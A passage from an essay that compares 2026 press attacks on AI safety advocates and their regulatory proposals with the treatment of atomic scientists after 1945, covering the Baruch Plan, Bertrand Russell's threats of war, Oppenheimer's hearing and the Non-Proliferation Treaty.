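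The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the most specific charge about Coxon. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon feared AI long before he joined the companies and that an organised ideological network helped him choose his timing. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fear is sincere, and notes that he left two months before his shares vested. As with Amodei's early warnings, a long-held belief is good evidence of sincerity. A sincere person can also plan their publicity carefully, which most people who want to change a law would consider sensible.

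### Five articles from different camps

Much of the hostile writing that September had no visible connection to the groups Johnston named. Five articles published between 15 and 22 September show how differently writers can use the idea of a power grab:

- Matthew Petti's article on the AI safety movement in Reason, a libertarian magazine
- Ahmed's *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026), in the left-leaning British newspaper Byline Times
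- Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), in The New Republic, a liberal magazine
- Welborn's *AI Wizards Want to Govern the Muggles* (2026), on the conservative site HotAir, which mostly reproduces part of a Breitbart newsletter
- Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry.

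| Article | Who stands accused | Power they supposedly want | Grounds for the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The AI safety movement, including heads of AI companies | To keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" | A shared, almost religious belief in superintelligence, and a scenario that ends in world government |
| Ahmed | AI companies | Restrictions on smaller rivals, and more influence over regulation | The extinction warnings are unproven |
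| Noah | Anthropic and OpenAI | To design their own regulation | The danger of regulatory capture |
| Welborn | A "cabal" of the biggest AI companies | Rules that hold down competitors | The talk of antitrust waivers, and a claim that Anthropic funds METR |
| Foundation for Freedom Online | Evaluators, donors and former researchers of disinformation | Control over what AI tools may say and who may use them | Careers, funding and personal opinions |

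The evidence varies in quality. Petti relies mainly on *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known people in AI safety. In the more optimistic one, the US government puts all the AI companies under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. As Petti rightly says, this sounds dystopian to many people, but it is a forecast rather than a proposal, and Amodei had asked for nothing like it. Petti argues more convincingly that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about AI and less able to defend itself against harmful uses. That would be a serious harm even if everyone who supported the ban was sincere.

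HotAir relies on a mocking post on X for its claim about METR's funding, and the post gives no amount. Barnes and colleagues' experiment on conflicts of interest suggests that accusations like this can be effective without much detail.

Foundation for Freedom Online gives more detail, but the detail often does not fully support the claims in its summary. It says that Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in 2023, had lobbied for the censorship of Donald Trump. Its evidence is a 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board, in which Ovadya outlined alternatives to either banning Trump or simply restoring his account, such as a seven-day delay on his posts. Readers may object to these ideas, but the OpenAI programme awarded ten grants of $100,000 and did not give Ovadya control over any model's output. The article also criticises METR because its chief executive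 has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR can test a model.

The article does make one argument that deserves an answer, which is that AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups interpret the alarming results, donors pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more powerful evaluators. Richard Ngo had made a similar point from inside the field. Having the government pay the evaluators is one remedy for Karpf's doubts about their independence, and it would also weaken this loop.

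The writers also want incompatible things, so no single change to Amodei's plan could have satisfied all five. Noah calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, and objects only to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Petti fears government control. If Congress moved the evaluators from the companies to a federal agency, it would address much of Noah's complaint but somewhat strengthen Petti's. Ahmed objects to restrictions on smaller rivals, and an exemption for small developers might partly address that objection. The HotAir extract contains no proposal.

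They also disagree about whether the researchers are sincere. Petti thinks the researchers really believe in superintelligence and are dangerous partly for that reason, so a reader who agrees may trust their honesty and still refuse them any authority. HotAir treats the warnings as a lucrative way of persuading Washington. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, takes HotAir's view from the left, arguing that the American companies are scared of competition and would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. A reader who accepts this argument has a reason to doubt the danger as well as the people describing it.

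### What content analyses add

The five articles were picked for their variety, so they cannot show how common any of these views are. Researchers measure that with content analysis, in which they sample articles by a fixed rule and several people code each one with the same questions. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues coded AI coverage in five major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. The main topics were business and technology, and articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but discussed the risks more specifically. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford coded eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements and initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning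 ones to ethical problems such as discrimination and privacy.

Journalists were already relying on industry in 2018, which makes it less surprising that company leaders dominate the argument over AI safety. But both of these studies predate the proposals, and neither coded whether an article questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. A useful new analysis would sample articles from before and after September 2026 and code who proposes a measure, who would gain from it, and whether the article disputes the danger, the measure or the speaker's honesty.

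### A response to the proposals, or a campaign in search of a target

Some of the attacks clearly followed safety advocates' proposals. METR attracted more hostility after Amodei suggested it as an evaluator. Six days after he said that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. The waiver request gave critics a concrete, reasonable objection that they could not have made to a warning alone.

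But the general accusation is older. In April 2026, The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* called AI safety "ideological enforcement". The Dossier is Schachtel's newsletter, so it is not an entirely independent source. The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller first published his attack the day before Amodei's essay appeared. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) accuses AI executives of engineering a panic and says that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how it is governed. When The Lever republished the piece, its editors added a note about Amodei's call and said that Stoller's central point was unchanged.

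The dates do not settle the matter, because earlier attacks were often responses to earlier proposals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, published before Coxon resigned, argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei had requested in June. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* had mocked that request within days. Even Coxon went beyond reporting a danger when he told Fox News that countries had no choice but to cooperate. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked two days after Amodei's essay whether such warnings were an excuse for global control.

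The public mood mattered as well. Fortune (2026) points out that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, data centres were not yet a political issue and his warning had no wider discontent to draw on. By 2026 that discontent existed, so Coxon's similar message reached far more people and was a much greater threat to opponents of regulation. On this account, a well-funded opponent would have attacked Coxon whatever remedy he preferred.

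Both explanations can be true. An industry group that wants no regulation has a reason to attack any effective advocate, and a proposal that concentrates power gives it an argument that people outside the industry will repeat. A better test would track how the same accounts respond when safety researchers report a dangerous flaw and ask for nothing, and when they ask for new controls. If attacks came as quickly and as often after the reports that asked for nothing, milder proposals would do little to protect the researchers. If attacks mainly followed requests for controls, and came from unpaid critics as well as industry groups, the proposals would be the more likely cause.

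## Nuclear weapons: the atomic scientists and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

It is too early to know whether the attacks on AI safety advocates in September 2026 did lasting harm. American physicists faced comparable attacks after August 1945, when they warned that atomic bombs could destroy civilisation and proposed who should control them. Historians have had eighty years to study what happened to these physicists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to its other members. These two cases offer some evidence on whether scientists who ask for central control lose trust, and whether an openly unequal authority can keep its legitimacy.

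### The May-Johnson bill

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping control of US atomic research. The army helped to draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and serving officers could have sat on the commission. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, leading scientists on the wartime bomb project, found the bill acceptable, though with some misgivings. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected to it. They had put up with military control during the war but wanted to exchange results freely in peacetime. They particularly disliked the proposed penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaching security.

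The objectors began lobbying within weeks. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, cite the historian Jessica Wang, who found that about thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn and "built influence in excess of their numbers". TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some even talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. In November, scientists from the bomb project founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists, which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. According to Atomic Archive, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed McMahon's bill partly because it gave the military such a small role. In August 1946 Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission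 in charge of atomic energy.

These scientists gained influence while fighting a concentration of power, which fits Richard Ngo's argument. But they had also just built the weapon that many Americans credited with ending the war. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article that called them "awesome creatures". Congress might therefore have listened to them whatever they asked for.

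The senior scientists who backed the bill are a better test of how such support affects trust. In October 1945 the physicist Herbert Anderson wrote to a colleague that his confidence in Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton was shaken. He believed somebody had duped them, so he doubted their judgement more than their honesty. This is only one letter, but it is a rare record of a scientist trusting colleagues less because they had supported a measure that concentrated power. Oppenheimer, at least, seems to have regained trust quickly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the atomic scientists' movement supported him within months as he drafted a far more ambitious plan.

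### One owner for the world's uranium

Many of the scientists who rejected a military commission at home wanted a much stronger international authority. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee on international control under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had headed a large public electricity agency. Oppenheimer led the committee's consultants and wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

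His group reasoned that if every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to rely on the plants' own staff to prove that no material was secretly going into bombs. The group therefore proposed that no country should run such plants. A United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the mines, carry out every activity with military uses and do its own research, including research on weapons. Countries could still operate power stations with fuel from the Authority. Inspectors would no longer have to trace small diversions of material, because any national plant able to make bomb fuel would itself be a violation.

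The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country could seize them all if the system collapsed. The plan also relied on "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists and Groves soon called this impractical, and they were right. The report did not specify what would happen to the existing American bombs, probably on purpose, because some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted to give them to the United Nations.

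MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, closely resembles this Authority. The Authority would have given important jobs to internationally minded scientists, so a suspicious reader could have accused Oppenheimer's colleagues of seeking power for people like themselves.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it significantly. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, whereas Baruch put punishment first. A few days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a rival one.

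| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would own mines and dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority would run dangerous plants; private companies could mine and refine | Each country |
| When America would give up its bombs | At the end of several stages, with no date | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
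| How violators would be punished | Mainly left to other countries, which would have early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Under each country's own laws |
| The Security Council veto | No proposal to abolish it | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The stages of Baruch's plan favoured the country that already had the bomb, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and factories while the United States went on making weapons. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its raw materials. He said the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

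Inspectors under the Baruch Plan could also have found Soviet targets for an American attack. The United Nations offered the Soviet Union little protection against this, because the United States and its allies dominated the organization. The physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American". In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it.

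A fairer offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. By mid-1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better diplomacy could not easily have solved the problem of inspections either, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have left Soviet leaders feeling exposed to attack.

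Stalin distrusted the country making the offer, and nothing suggests that a better opinion of Oppenheimer would have changed his mind. The Chinese government may likewise judge the draft agreement on superintelligence mainly by whether the first inspections would expose China more than the United States.

### What Americans thought of the scientists

Pollsters in the 1940s asked more about the bomb than about the people who had made it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. A month later, only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67% wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, which would have let every country keep its weapons. The gap suggests that people liked the idea of restraint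 much more than that of an authority with power to impose it.

People could oppose international control without thinking poorly of the scientists. In 1947 the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans to rate the standing of ninety occupations. About half of the respondents had no opinion of nuclear physicists, but the rest gave them a score of 86 out of 100, the same as lawyers and dentists. By 1963 their score was 92, and only Supreme Court justices and doctors ranked higher. The campaign for international control evidently did not ruin the profession's reputation, though the surveys measured prestige rather than trust, and most nuclear physicists had never campaigned for anything.

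Officials were much less respectful. The diplomat George Kennan met members of the scientists' movement in 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". After a meeting in which Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking. Both men thought the scientists did not understand politics, which was enough to make their advice easy to ignore. Neither doubted the scientists' physics or accused them of lying.

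Other officials suspected the scientists of disloyalty, which was more dangerous. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate. Churchill said Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin in favour of international control. The FBI later collected more than 1,500 pages on Albert Einstein. Bohr's and Szilard's proposals plainly aroused suspicion because they involved talking to Moscow. But many atomic scientists also had foreign friends and left-wing opinions, which would have interested the FBI even without any proposals.

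Good forecasts did little to protect the scientists. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. In September 1944, the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The public gave Groves's estimate more weight because people assumed he knew the most secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, long after the talks on international control had failed.

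News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 also reduced support for international control. Even some scientists became less supportive, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. The scandal made the proposals look riskier, although they had not changed. Researchers who poll people before and after a proposal about AI could easily mistake the effect of such an event for a reaction to the proposal.

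### Bertrand Russell's threat of war

Some supporters of international control were willing to impose it by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell also advocated such threats, though many people knew him as a pacifist.

In October 1945 Russell called for a confederation, led by the United States, that would be too strong for anyone to resist. If the Soviet Union would not join after time to reflect, he wrote, a cause for war "would not be difficult to find". After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, he argued repeatedly that the West should threaten war to make it accept international control. According to Blitz's reconstruction in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, Russell most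 wanted a Soviet agreement. Failing that, he preferred war while only America had the bomb to war after both sides had it, and he preferred either war to submitting to Stalin. A threat might produce the agreement, and if it failed, war would at least come before the Soviet Union had the bomb. He later acknowledged that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Blitz argues that Russell threatened war to prevent it, and so did not advocate preventive war. Perkins (1994) holds that he did advocate it, conditionally. Bone remarks that one could easily argue that the two positions were never far apart logically.

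Many listeners missed Russell's condition. When he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, he compared an early war with a late one on the assumption that Soviet aggression continued. The newspaper Reynolds News reported that he had presented war before Russia got the bomb as the only alternative to surrender. Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister who had heard the talk as a schoolboy, still remembered it half a century later as a recommendation to launch a nuclear attack. Vice simplified Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on air strikes in a similar way. Someone who proposes force only as a last resort can expect people to forget that condition.

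Russell's later denials made matters worse. At first he was mostly accurate, admitting he had favoured threats but denying he had urged an immediate war. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive war "a Communist invention". The next year a magazine printed a private 1948 letter in which he predicted that a war with Russia would set Western Europe back by centuries and added, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worthwhile." In a 1959 BBC interview, John Freeman asked whether he had advocated a preventive war against communism. According to The Spectator (1996), Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He then said he had completely forgotten ever favouring threats, although he had admitted it in print several times.

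Blitz attributes Russell's denials to exasperation and confusion, but two of Russell's biographers were less forgiving. Ronald Clark thought Russell was trying to hide his warlike period, and Ray Monk saw a cover-up that began as a way to protect his standing with the Labour Party. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's argument for candour lacks an example of an audience discovering a concealed proposal, and Russell's case comes close to being one. By Blitz's account, the denials damaged the biographers' confidence in Russell even though his original statements had been public.

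Russell kept a large following, but his statements gave opponents a way to discredit his later campaigns. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club condemned his recent statements as incompatible with being its president. Bone reports that the vote was 28 to 8 and that only 50 of the club's 422 members attended. Russell resigned. Two weeks after the vote he was in Stockholm to accept the Nobel Prize in Literature, and in 1958 he became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. But when a schoolboy who admired him refused to join his school's cadet corps in the early 1960s, a naval commander told the boy not to believe anything Russell said, because Russell had once advocated war with Russia.

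### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer suffered the most famous loss of official trust, but his case is weak evidence of how proposals for central control affect trust. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance, and the following spring a three-man board heard the case against him. Nearly all the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his conduct when a friend approached him during the war about passing information to the Soviet Union. He admitted lying to security officers about the approach.

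One charge against Oppenheimer did concern his policy advice. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission alleged that he kept opposing the project after Truman had approved it. That advice had nothing to do with putting atomic energy under one authority. Supporting the Acheson-Lilienthal plan could hardly have been an offence, since Truman's government had adopted a version of it. Oppenheimer had lost faith in international control by 1947, when he asked an American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

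The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and it described his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as disturbing. In June 1954 the commission upheld the result by four votes to one. The majority said it based its decision on his character and associations, not his opinions about the bomb. Many historians doubt this, partly because the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had clashed with him over policy and disliked him personally. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

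Oppenheimer's unpopular advice probably gave his enemies a reason to revive old accusations, but his case does not show that anyone distrusted him for proposing an international authority. Although he lost the trust of officials, he kept that of much of his profession. Many physicists rallied to him and shunned Edward Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer if public matters rested in other hands. Surveying only officials or only physicists would therefore have given the wrong answer about the other group.

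### The treaty's unequal bargain

With no international owner for atomic energy, more countries built bombs. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Governments responded with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968.

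The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets international inspectors check its civilian plants. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, undertake in Article VI, which sets no deadline or penalty, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

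India refused to sign the treaty and called it "nuclear apartheid". The politician Jaswant Singh made this charge in a 1998 essay in Foreign Affairs, soon after India had tested nuclear weapons. He asked why, if the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons believed the weapons kept them safe, the same reasoning should not apply to India. Singh had an interest in defending his own government's weapons, but the inequality he described is real. The treaty's cut-off date has no connection with how careful or peaceful a government is.

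Whether the five have kept their promise depends on the measure. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia cut their arsenals. Yet more than half a century after the promise took effect, all five still rely on nuclear weapons and are modernising them. Members without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressure in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely rather than for another fixed period.

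In 2017 many of the dissatisfied countries adopted a second agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. The vote was 122 to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part, and none has joined. Supporters of the ban stayed in the older treaty. They evidently objected to the privilege of the five but wanted to keep the rule that stops their neighbours from building bombs.

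### The failed conference of 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. In May 2026 they failed to adopt one for the third time in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had offered four versions, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that he called the failure "disastrous for this regime".

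Observers disagree about how far the inequality was to blame. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause. Countries could not agree on a paragraph that addressed Iran's breaches of the treaty and stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a proposal to improve the review process. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) also describes a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. But Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the breakdown to differing views on disarmament.

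Both accounts may be partly right. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, writes that the quarrels over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. The Arms Control Association, in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), blames the Iran dispute for the lack of a final document but also criticises the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, writes that six months later members remained divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the original bargain.

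By other measures the treaty has done very well. It had 191 parties at the time of the conference, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. American security guarantees, the expense of a weapons programme and the threat of sanctions also discouraged governments from seeking nuclear weapons.

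Near-universal membership is also imperfect evidence of legitimacy. A government may stay because it accepts that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have a right to their position, or because it fears a nuclear-armed neighbour and would face serious consequences for leaving. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that members still supported the treaty strongly in their speeches but did much less to carry out its commitments. An unequal regime can evidently last for more than fifty years while its members keep most of its rules and grow more impatient with the states that benefit most.

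### What carries over to AI

The countries that complain of nuclear apartheid direct their anger at governments, especially those of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and very little of it at the scientists who devised methods of inspection. If the United States and China led an unequal agreement on AI, people would probably resent those two countries most, and the researchers who had suggested the agreement much less. A researcher who went to work for the enforcing body might be treated differently, but the nuclear treaty is not a good test of that.

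The nuclear comparison also shows a difference between two AI proposals that critics often treat alike. MAGIC would let one body build advanced AI while everyone else had to give it up, so outsiders would have good reason to demand a share of the benefits and a say in its decisions. The record of Article VI suggests that a promise to share power later needs a deadline and some means of enforcement. Scher and colleagues' worldwide ban would also bind the leading powers, so it is more like the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, though some countries would still have more say than others.

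Money matters more in the AI debate than it did in the nuclear one. The atomic scientists owned no nuclear companies, because governments paid for and controlled the technology in its early decades. The critics Zaidi and Dafoe describe called the scientists naive or disloyal, but none accused them of wanting to get rich. Their experience is therefore a better guide to how people might treat academic and non-profit researchers than to how they will treat company heads. Private control of AI would also complicate an international agreement. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that organisations such as the United Nations are often badly suited to having companies participate directly, and sometimes strongly oppose it.

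The physicists also did not have to convince anyone that the danger was real, because the bombing of Hiroshima had shown it before their campaign began. An official who despised their politics could still accept that atomic bombs destroy cities. Many of the harms that AI researchers warn of have not happened, so people have to take more of the argument on trust, and a similar loss of credibility could do AI researchers more damage. Zaidi and Dafoe add that atomic programmes were easier to verify from outside, so an AI treaty might need more intrusive inspections than the ones Stalin refused.

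Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons choose which part of nuclear history to use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews these comparisons and finds that researchers tend to treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning, while others have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. American politicians also used this history in the early 1970s, when a congressional subcommittee issued *The Baruch Plan*, a study it hoped would help diplomats prepare for the next round of arms talks with Moscow.

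Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this limitation. They chose the 1940s because great powers seriously discussed giving up a dangerous technology then. They rely mostly on American sources and warn that the whole period is a single observation. One different decision could have changed the outcome. A historian who wanted to estimate how often scientists lose trust by proposing controls would have to start with a list of such scientists chosen without regard to how famous they became. The list would include the biologists who in 1974 proposed that they and their colleagues pause certain genetic-engineering experiments.
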